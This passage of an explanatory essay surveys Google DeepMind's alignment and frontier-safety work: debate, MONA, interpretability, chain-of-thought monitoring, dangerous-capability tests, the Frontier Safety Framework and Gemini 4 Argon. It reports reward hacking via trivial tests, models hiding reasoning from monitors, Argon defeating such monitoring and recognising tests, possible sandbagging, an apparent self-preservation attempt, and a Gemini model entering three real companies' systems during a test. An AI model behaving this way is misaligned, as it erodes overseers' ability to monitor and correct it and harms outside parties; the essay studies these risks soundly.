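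The team ran its own debates with models it had not trained to debate. Shah and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges who could not see the text did much worse with debate than judges who could, although in theory they should have done about as well. When the judge had all the information but was a weaker model, it was no more accurate after hearing a debate than when it answered alone. Stronger debaters helped only a little. The researchers thought the arguments were good but the models judged them poorly, so they planned to train the judges first.

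A judge may also lack the concepts needed to follow an argument. A reader of the 2024 update gave the example of an inventor who shows off a box that supposedly makes electricity forever by using it to light a lamp, to a judge who has never heard of the conservation of energy. Shah replied that the honest debater could break the principle down into claims about particular experiments, and that he did not expect the gap between debaters and judges to be too large for any explanation to work. His answer depends on developers keeping that gap small, for example by using each generation of AI to help supervise the next.

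The team also studied how people check facts with AI help. Evidence found by an AI made human raters much more accurate, but showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence as well could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

Shah and Farquhar say the oversight group now works mostly on debate experiments. The group has not published the recent ones, so it is unclear whether training the judges closed the gaps that the team found in 2024.

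### MONA

Amplified oversight is meant to help the judge notice bad behaviour. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to remove the reward for that behaviour even if the judge never notices it.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it when the program passes. With made-up numbers, the agent's choice of tests might have these consequences:

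| Tests the agent writes | Chance that its program passes | Average reward from the outcome | Overseer's approval of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With an outcome reward, the agent learns to write trivial tests, because the reward for the finished program also reinforces the earlier step of writing tests that are easy to pass. With MONA, the overseer scores the tests when the agent writes them, and nothing that happens later changes that score, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. It still learns to write working programs, because the second step has its own reward.

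The overseer gives trivial tests a low score because they look less useful, and doesn't have to suspect a trick. The training is "myopic" because later results don't affect the reward for a step, and the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer considers where the step is likely to lead. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as a person can see why they are good.

This is also the method's main drawback, because MONA gives the agent no reason to take the best first step if nobody can foresee its value. A very capable agent might also learn to mislead the overseer within a single step. Shah and colleagues noted that MONA matters most when people would not notice the cheating, which makes it hard to collect evidence that it has worked in a particular case. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) did show that MONA prevented cheating over several steps in language-model agents, including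 in a task like the one above.

The idea predates Uesato's 2022 work on process-based feedback. The 2025 paper cites a 2020 paper that he led for the point that short-sighted training removes the incentive to plan ways around a specification. The old team directly influenced alignment research here, though through Uesato's work on rewards rather than through the proofs.

### Sparse autoencoders and the "pragmatic" turn

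At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. A single number rarely stands for a single idea, because the model represents more ideas than a layer has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate the list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of learned features.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the dictionary holds three features: "France" is (1, 0), "cooking" is (0, 1) and "wine" is (0.6, 0.8). The layer's numbers are (3, 4). One could describe them as 3 × France + 4 × cooking, or as 5 × wine, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Training minimises

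(reconstruction error) + λ · (number of active features),

where λ sets how much to penalise extra features. Both descriptions are exact, so the error is zero, but the second uses one feature instead of two. The autoencoder therefore reports "wine". In a real model, researchers have to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

A larger λ gives simpler descriptions but loses more of the original information. In 2024 the team published two designs that improved this trade-off, and people who did not know which design had produced a feature found the new features no harder to interpret. The team then released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two open Google models with about two billion and nine billion parameters. Kohli and colleagues had wanted public tools of this kind in 2019, though Gemma Scope helps researchers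 study a model rather than test whether it meets a requirement.

In 2025 the team moved most of its interpretability effort away from sparse autoencoders. It had tried them on a variety of practical tasks and found mainly negative results, according to Shah and Farquhar. The group, led by Neel Nanda, now takes what it calls a pragmatic approach. It starts from an important problem, uses whatever method works, and measures progress on tasks that stand in for that problem.

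Earlier disappointing results supported the same conclusion. Researchers had tried and failed to work out how a model's early layers recall facts. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues tested a method meant to identify, without human labels, which statements a model represents as true. They found that it often picked out whatever feature was most prominent in the data.

One of the simpler tools is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. To detect whether a text is about wine, researchers use labelled examples to learn a weight for each number. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the layer above scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The model computes its internal numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The group helped build probes into Gemini that detect attempts at misuse.

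In the team's 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues gave two arguments against relying on probes. A probe finds only concepts that someone has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal unexpected ones. Probes also give little confidence, because they show only that a pattern in a model's activations correlates with a concept. Shah and colleagues guessed that interpretability would be most valuable where it gives high confidence, since it could then help decide whether a model is safe to release. They hoped that researchers might one day understand a model well enough to certify, without checking every input, that it produces only safe outputs. The Robust and Verified AI team had wanted the same kind of assurance from formal proof.

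The reply is that no current method comes close. Researchers have worked out the exact calculations inside a network mostly in toy models, and their partial accounts of larger models are often inaccurate. If powerful systems may arrive by 2030, a probe that catches some misuse now is worth having. This is a good reason to use probes to detect users with harmful intentions, who leave examples to learn from, but a weaker reason to use them on a model that hides its own aims, because nobody has reliable examples of that to label.

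The change was not complete, and the team has since released Gemma Scope 2, which includes sparse autoencoders for the newer Gemma 3 models. It has also taken up "model forensics", which means investigating suspicious behaviour to find its cause. In one case, the researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained a model's apparent attempt to preserve itself.

### Priorities in 2026

Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the team was "now fully in the midgame" and was focusing on getting its methods into Google's products and internal systems. In a new area called Deep Alignment, researchers study which stages of training give Gemini its safety properties and work with the Gemini teams to change them. The team used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks that models much like the current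 ones may do a large part of AI research, so aligning them matters directly.

Another priority is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Researchers had found that this text often misrepresents how a model reached its answer, and many concluded that it was of little use. The team argued that this happens mostly on easy tasks. A model can answer 7 × 8 without writing anything, so its written explanation may play no part in producing the answer. But it would probably have to write out the steps to plan a complicated act of sabotage, and a monitor could read them. In the team's experiments, models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning.

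The argument shows that the information must be in the text, but not that people can read it. Models write in ordinary language mostly because they learned from it, and training could change that. If developers punish a model for bad thoughts that a monitor finds, it may learn to hide them. The team has published guidance on when developers can safely train on the reasoning text. It also devised a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable, which will matter if companies adopt designs that reason internally.

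Shah and Farquhar believe their work helped persuade the industry to preserve readable reasoning. Other organisations have taken up the subject. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to study it with Irving's institute, as Isaac and Larter (2025) announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. The alignment team has also worked with Google's security teams to connect monitoring systems to AI agents that the company uses internally.

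The team's alignment tests come closest to the old practice of searching for failures. In some, researchers place a model in a situation taken from real use where it could sabotage its task, and check whether it does. An automated system called Gram generates such situations and then looks for the cause of any bad behaviour. Shah and Farquhar doubt that these tests would catch a very competent schemer, but the tests might catch an early one. Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. In one set of tests, Gemini behaved worse when it did, because it took the exercise as a test of its strategic skill.

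## Dangerous-capability evaluation at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety researchers, who began as part of the alignment team, test what a model can do and whether that ability would make severe harm possible, whereas the alignment team's sabotage tests measure how a model tends to behave.

### From bugs to dangerous abilities

Kohli's team counted behaviour as a bug if it broke a specification. A general-purpose language model can contribute to serious harm without any such bug. A model that finds a security flaw in a program at a user's request has done what its developers trained it to do. The harm depends on whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it.

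*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argued that current ways of building general-purpose AI systems tend to produce useful and harmful abilities together, and proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause extreme harm, and an alignment evaluation measures whether it is inclined to. Developers would use the results to decide how to train, release and protect a model. The paper's authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other organisations.

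To evaluate a dangerous capability, researchers need to describe a harm, choose a task that stands in for it, and make a serious attempt to get the model to do the task, but they don't need to define correct behaviour for every input.

### The first tests, on Gemini 1.0

In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published dangerous-capability tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could acquire resources and keep itself running without help) and self-reasoning (whether it could reason about its own situation and change it).

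Many tasks were too hard for the models of the time, and a list of failures would not have shown how close a model came to succeeding. The researchers therefore divided long tasks into milestones and measured, in bits, how much help a model needed from a human expert. An expert who picks the best of eight suggested next steps supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A model that finishes a task with 3 bits of help is much nearer to doing it alone than one that needs 30.

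The technical report on the Gemini 1.0 models, *Gemini* (2023), gives results in much the same areas. With access to a command line, the models solved entry-level "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They struggled with puzzles that needed longer exploration and planning. Agents built on the models were not close to completing most of the self-proliferation tasks. Without hints, the models generally failed to identify opportunities to modify the computer systems they ran on. Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

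### The Frontier Safety Framework

Two months later, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced rules for acting on such results. The rules centre on critical capability levels. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. The table shows the levels in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

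| Critical capability level | What a model at this level can do or has done | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, systematically and substantially enough to add such harm | 2+ |
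| Machine-learning research acceleration 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Machine-learning research automation 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to copy it. Someone who steals the weights may be able to remove every safeguard. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

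No test score defines these levels, so Google DeepMind has to judge how its test results relate to them. It also can't be sure that a model has reached the acceleration level until AI progress has sped up, because the definition describes a speedup that has already happened.

For each critical level, the researchers set an alert threshold for their early-warning tests, low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching the level. Suppose a critical level corresponded to solving 20 test challenges, and models usually solved four more in each round of testing. If the alert were set at 16, a model that solved 15 would not trigger it, but would reach only 19 by the next round. If progress doubled to eight challenges per round, the same model would reach 23 without any warning. The researchers would then have to test more often or lower the alert threshold.

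An alert leads to closer analysis, with outside experts where needed, and to a response plan. If the model still seems far from the critical level, the plan may be only to move the threshold. A model that reaches a critical level for misuse needs more:

1. Developers build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and closing abusers' accounts.
2. They test whether people can get round the safeguards.
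3. They write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. An internal governance body has to accept the argument before the company releases the model outside Google.

Google DeepMind can continue developing a model that reaches a level, but it must still judge that the weights are secure enough. The steps above apply only to external release for the misuse levels, but they also apply to high-risk use inside Google for the machine-learning research levels.

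The company may also take other developers' models into account, because if a rival's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. That is reasonable for any single release, but it lets one careless developer lower the standard for everyone else.

### Four versions in two years

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Version 2.0, of February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend, according to its AGORA entry. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind applied it in the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers harmful manipulation and takes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment.

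Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, combined its treatment of misalignment and machine-learning research and introduced two tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can find out enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control.

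Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in mid-2026. The company's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, uses the same tracked level for stealth.

### Results from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Its average result on machine-learning research tasks was below the human baseline, but in two cases its best attempt beat the best expert-written solution. The best attempt matters more than the average here because a researcher can run many attempts, score them and keep the best.

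The model was also significantly better than earlier ones at helping with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and none of the models in the extra tests reached the critical level. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, describes a cyber test with eight challenges that measure four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and avoiding detection.

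Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the main finding of its 217-page safety report. Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching three thresholds:

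- the critical level for cyberattacks;
- the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because of the biological information it can supply;
- the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

This is weaker than saying that Argon has reached them, but it is a clear change from 2025, when the company could say that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level.

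Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of that research are being automated, but people remain involved. The company can base this assessment on its own rate of progress as well as on test scores.

Argon's results on ordinary cyber benchmarks are consistent with its safety tests. It scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, tying for first place, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google also said the model had found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed.

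Google first gave selected cyber defenders a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. Ordinary customers were to get Argon later, after internal and external red teams had tested its safeguards. The safeguards have a stated requirement to refuse certain requests, and testers search for ways to make them fail. This testing is the framework's closest counterpart to the old team's adversarial testing, and the Argon report covers it in a section called "Adversarial Robustness".

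### What a failed search is worth

The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability means that no prompt, set of tools, number of attempts or amount of extra training would get it to do the task. Like a proof, the claim covers every case. But a verifier has no specification to work with, because "severe harm" is no easier to define mathematically than harmful text. The network may also change, because someone who steals the weights can retrain it.

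As in adversarial testing, a failed search shows only that the testers did not find the ability. If a model solves a hacking challenge in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only failures (0.98¹⁰), while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Better instructions or tools would also raise the success rate. A dangerous model can therefore look safe if the testers put in less effort than attackers would.

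Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk. To compensate, it makes its tests conservative by trying to give the model suitable tools and computing power, and by setting alerts below the critical level. The Argon report also has sections on independent external testing for each kind of misuse. For machine-learning research, the company does not expect anyone else to try much harder than Google does. That is plausible, but it offers no reassurance about cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a hostile group may have more motive than a tester.

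A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, according to Mowshowitz, though he found mixed evidence on whether this changes its behaviour. In one example, Argon rejected a form of sabotage, reasoning that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason would not apply if the model expected nobody to be watching. Argon could also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it had a motive to, though this made it worse at hard tasks. The report on Argon covers possible deliberate underperformance in the biological and chemical tests, a problem that did not arise with the team's image classifiers.

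Positive results can also overstate real-world risk. Solving a prepared puzzle is only a proxy for attacking a real organisation, and a person with the model's help may still lack the money, equipment or patience to cause harm.

### Late reports and an undisclosed incident

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google replied that the March version was experimental and that documentation would follow. It published the documentation after people outside the company had already started using the model. In the July 2025 edition of its comparison, the Future of Life Institute rated the detail of Google DeepMind's chemical and biological testing as moderate and that of Anthropic's as high.

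The Argon report is much longer, and Google DeepMind wrote that it had expanded its reporting because rapid progress calls for more transparency. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's latest card to 13 October 2026, about two weeks after the announcement. Mowshowitz still complained that he often could not tell what a score meant, and that Google compared Argon with whichever older Gemini model made Argon look better. He also noted that companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then make an overall judgement, which works only if the people in charge take safety seriously. He thought the major developers' decisions had been reasonable so far.

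Outsiders have little power to check such judgements. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but called the new governance section thin and found limited external accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

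In September 2026 Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The outside firm Irregular was running the test, which involved a fictional company, and the model had internet access it should not have had. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said the model had mistaken the companies' sites for part of the exercise and had stopped each time before doing further damage.

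Google argued it did not need to announce the incident because the model had not acted against its training and the safety checks had worked. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised the company for keeping quiet for months. Irregular said it had told the affected developers in late July, so Google had probably known for at least seven weeks. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported that Google did notify the authorities.

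The failure was in the test, although Google's explanation is about the model's intentions. Keeping the agent from reaching any computer outside the test is a precise requirement that ordinary software can enforce, whatever the model tries to do. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular's tests, so the weakness was not specific to Gemini.

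### Members of the old team

Dvijotham is the only former member of the Robust and Verified AI team with a known connection to this work. The connection is the interests listed on his MATS profile, which are not evidence that he runs or designs Google DeepMind's own tests.

None of the team's seven members or eight regular co-authors wrote the 2023 paper on extreme risks, the 2024 paper on the first tests, the announcement of the framework, or the October 2026 post on Argon's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). (The Kumar credited on the 2024 paper is Ramana Kumar, not M. Pawan Kumar.) Some may have helped without credit, but the people who built this programme came from elsewhere, several of them from the alignment team.

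## Why proofs did not reach large models

Google DeepMind now tests its largest models without trying to prove anything about the networks themselves. There are four plausible explanations. Large networks may be too hard to verify, or perhaps nobody knows how to write down what a language model should do. Verified networks were also less accurate, and their guarantees had doubtful practical value. Finally, the company's priorities and publication rules changed. More than one of these may be true, but the reasons proofs never reached language models may not explain why most of the team also stopped working on small networks.

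### Scale

Most verified networks use ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that without ReLUs, verification reduces to linear programming, which computers can do efficiently. But each ReLU can be on or off, so each one doubles the number of possible cases.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks that advise drones on avoiding other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which could each be on or off, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. They put off choosing between on and off for as long as they could, and many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter. They proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away.

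They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a solution is easy to check once someone has found it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve all of them, and most computer scientists think none exists. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The puzzle is to find true or false values for a, b, c and so on that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c". True becomes 1 and false becomes 0.
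2. The network has one ReLU for each condition. For this one, it computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 if it holds.
3. Inputs can also be fractions, so the network adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This is 0.3 when x = 0.3 and 0.2 when x = 0.8, and it is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses this term to build test problems for verifiers.
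4. The output is the sum of all these terms, which is zero only if the inputs solve the puzzle.

Proving the specification "the output is always above zero" therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly verify any ReLU network could quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

The problem is hard even for networks with a single layer, according to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that it is also hard for deep networks with one input and only four units per layer. They encode all the puzzle's answers in that one input, as the digits of a number in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or about 0.453. The layers then read the digits one by one. The problem is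 easy with one unit per layer, and whether it is hard with two or three is still unknown.

Proving that a neural network is robust, meaning that no bad input exists, is co-NP-complete, according to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024). A single counterexample is easy to check, but a proof that none exists may have to be extremely long.

These hardness results don't explain much by themselves, because they concern the worst case and Katz and colleagues published theirs before the team did most of its work. In 2019 Kohli told Wiblin and Harris there was reason for optimism, because engineers have good tools for settling whether many real programs will eventually stop, even though no program can decide this for every program. The hardness results also apply only to exact methods. Interval bound propagation, which is inexact, remains fast however large the network is.

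Fast methods produce looser bounds as networks get deeper. Suppose one layer turns x and y into x + y and x − y, and the next adds and subtracts those two results and halves them, which returns the original x and y. If both inputs are between −0.1 and 0.1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 after the first layer and the same after the second, twice the true range of the final outputs. After 20 such layers, the computed range is −102.4 to 102.4, which is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

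Better methods track how x and y are related, which would solve this example, but they need more computation and still lose some precision at the ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues suggested that networks for harder problems have to be less linear, which loosens the bounds further.

The sizes of the networks show how far verification would have to go:

| Network | Size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance, 2017 | 300 ReLUs | Several properties, proved over whole regions of inputs |
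| CIFAR-10 classifiers, 2022 | About 2 million parameters | Robustness, proved for some images |
| ImageNet classifier with a noise remover, 2022 | 857 million parameters | Statistical, for a procedure that adds noise and takes a vote |
| Gopher, DeepMind's language model | 280 billion parameters | None known |

Gopher has about 140,000 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The best verifier in the 2022 work took an average of 113 seconds per image on one of those classifiers. If verification time grew only in proportion to size, which is very optimistic, one proof about Gopher would take about half a year.

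Bunel and colleagues, four of whom had worked on verification for the team, gave direct evidence for this explanation in 2024. They wrote that researchers had scaled training to models with billions of parameters while verification remained "computationally challenging", so they chose a simple network for their own proofs.

The ImageNet result is evidence against network size being the obstacle, because that kind of guarantee hardly depends on size. However, the method adds noise to pixels, and while a slightly noisy photograph still shows the same thing, there is no equally safe way to add noise to a sentence.

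Scale also doesn't explain why the team did less work on small networks. In 2017, researchers could verify tiny but important networks, such as those that help aircraft avoid collisions, and the team could have specialised in them.

### Specifications

The team could write its robustness requirement for images in one line. A similar requirement for a harmless chatbot might be that harm(reply to x) ≤ 0 for every conversation x, but nobody has a formula for harm.

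Kohli thought in 2019 that specification was the more serious obstacle. "You can only verify what you can specify," he told Wiblin and Harris. He saw verification as a very hard search problem that researchers could work towards solving. But he thought nobody knew what richer requirements people would want to check, or in what language to write them.

He gave the example of telling someone to watch for cars, described as things with four wheels that can drive themselves. When a child goes past on a four-wheeled scooter, the listener calls it a car, and the speaker explains that a car is bigger and people sit inside it. People can repair a bad definition like this because they share most of their concepts, but a verifier would prove the property exactly as it was first defined.

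Kohli also distinguished concepts that can be written as equations, such as arithmetic, from concepts that cannot, such as a cat. Researchers can check a network against an equation for the first kind. Five years later, Bunel and colleagues verified compressed sensing networks, whose task is of the first kind. They explained their choice by writing that for most prediction tasks "even defining the correct response for every input is challenging". This is probably the clearest reason that members of the old team have published for choosing a verification problem.

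One reply is that engineers can specify how the whole system should behave instead. For example, they can require a car to keep two metres away from every object around it without defining what a pedestrian is. CaMeL similarly protects AI agents through the software around the model.

Some requirements for language models are also easy to write, such as a rule that a model must never print a particular password. The network's size is the obstacle to proving this, but a proof would add little, because a short program can block any reply that contains the password. The program would miss a password spelled backwards, and a requirement that covered every disguise would be hard to write.

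This explanation also fits the timing poorly. Kohli described the specification problem in June 2019, in the middle of the team's most productive period for verification papers, so knowing about it evidently did not stop the team. The problem does help explain why some members next worked on the Sparrow chatbot. People judged case by case whether Sparrow followed its rules, which were an attempt to specify behaviour that no formula captures.

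### Lost accuracy and tiny changes

Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that he did not see safety work as a tax on development. He said a driver going one kilometre will probably arrive safely without a seatbelt, but on a trip around the world, the drivers who arrive will be the ones who wore seatbelts.

Training networks so that their robustness could be proved made them much less accurate, however. Even networks trained with the improved methods of 2023 misclassified more than three quarters of small, unaltered ImageNet images. One reason is that a network's outputs are easiest to bound when it is nearly linear around each image, which limits the distinctions it can make. Bunel and colleagues listed accuracy versus robustness among the "natural trade-offs" between specifications.

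People might have accepted this drawback if the proofs had protected against common failures. But few users will encounter a photograph in which someone has changed every pixel by a tiny amount, and an attacker who can alter the image can often show the system a different one instead. The team found that its navigation agents failed in ordinary, unaltered mazes.

The team replied in its 2019 post that tiny pixel changes had been a good testbed. This is convincing for the team's methods, since the lesson about weak attacks applied equally to Gemini, and adversarial training helped protect both Gemini and SynthID. The argument is weaker for the proofs, because much of the later verification work by members of the team still used the same small images and the same kind of change. Kohli had warned in the interview that solving a data set does not mean solving the problem it represents.

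The loss of accuracy cannot be the whole explanation either. Accuracy falls when networks are trained to be easy to verify, but some of the team's methods also worked on ordinarily trained networks, though with looser results. The compressed sensing networks made no mistakes on any permitted signal, so a network can be both accurate and verified when its task has a complete specification.

### Products, priorities and publication

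Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it feared for its search business (Fortune, 2026). It merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the laboratory has since organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini. A former engineer told her that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

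Even very successful research groups lost people to this change, including the one that built AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. According to a July 2026 Financial Times report that Nolan cites, DeepMind had reassigned most of AlphaFold2's original authors over the previous year, some to Gemini projects and others to other scientific work. If the company could break up that team, it would have had little reason to protect a small verification group with no product.

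But the verification group had already changed by then, so neither the code red nor the merger can have started the shift, although they may have made it harder to reverse. A wave of resignations cannot have started it either. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind was still hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one.

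Kohli may have pursued protein structure because it was the more promising problem, without any pressure to build products. This is an inference from the dates, which fit this earlier incentive better than product pressure. By 2019 he also ran DeepMind's science programme, and he told Wiblin and Harris that the laboratory always asked whether a problem was the most challenging one it could work on. His science team had taken on protein structure with AlphaFold, for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper later won a share of a Nobel Prize.

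DeepMind's publication rules complicate any count of its papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Research that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques became especially hard to publish. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

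Nicholas Carlini, who had joined Google Brain in 2018 and was never on Kohli's team, left for Anthropic in March 2025. In a post about his departure, he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the previous several years, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and kept the details of his complaints private.

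His account is good evidence that Google DeepMind's published papers understate its security research, but weaker evidence that they understate its verification research. A proof that a small network recovers 50 numbers correctly wouldn't help a competitor or make a product look bad, so a reviewer would have little reason to block it. A slow approval process could still discourage people from writing such papers.

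Fewer papers may therefore mean less publishing, less research, or both. Up to 2022, the group more likely did less research, since its joint papers became rare before the merger and the reported restrictions. After 2024, it is much harder to tell the two explanations apart from outside.

### What the people involved have said

It is unclear whether any member of the team has explained in print why the team changed course. Kohli's interview predates the change. Bunel and colleagues mention scale, specifications and the trade-off with accuracy, but only to explain the choices in a single paper. Carlini gives his own reasons, not the team's. Any link between the four explanations and the team's decisions is therefore an inference.

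Contracts may be one reason for the silence. Some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain have a clause that bans them for life from criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff on 30 October 2026 that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. In early November Google said it had removed the lifetime restriction for new hires, but existing contracts stayed the same. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff want it removed from those too.

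It is not known whether any of the seven members signed such a clause. Even if they did, the clause would not stop them from writing that the proofs had become too difficult or that another problem looked more interesting, because neither statement criticises Google.
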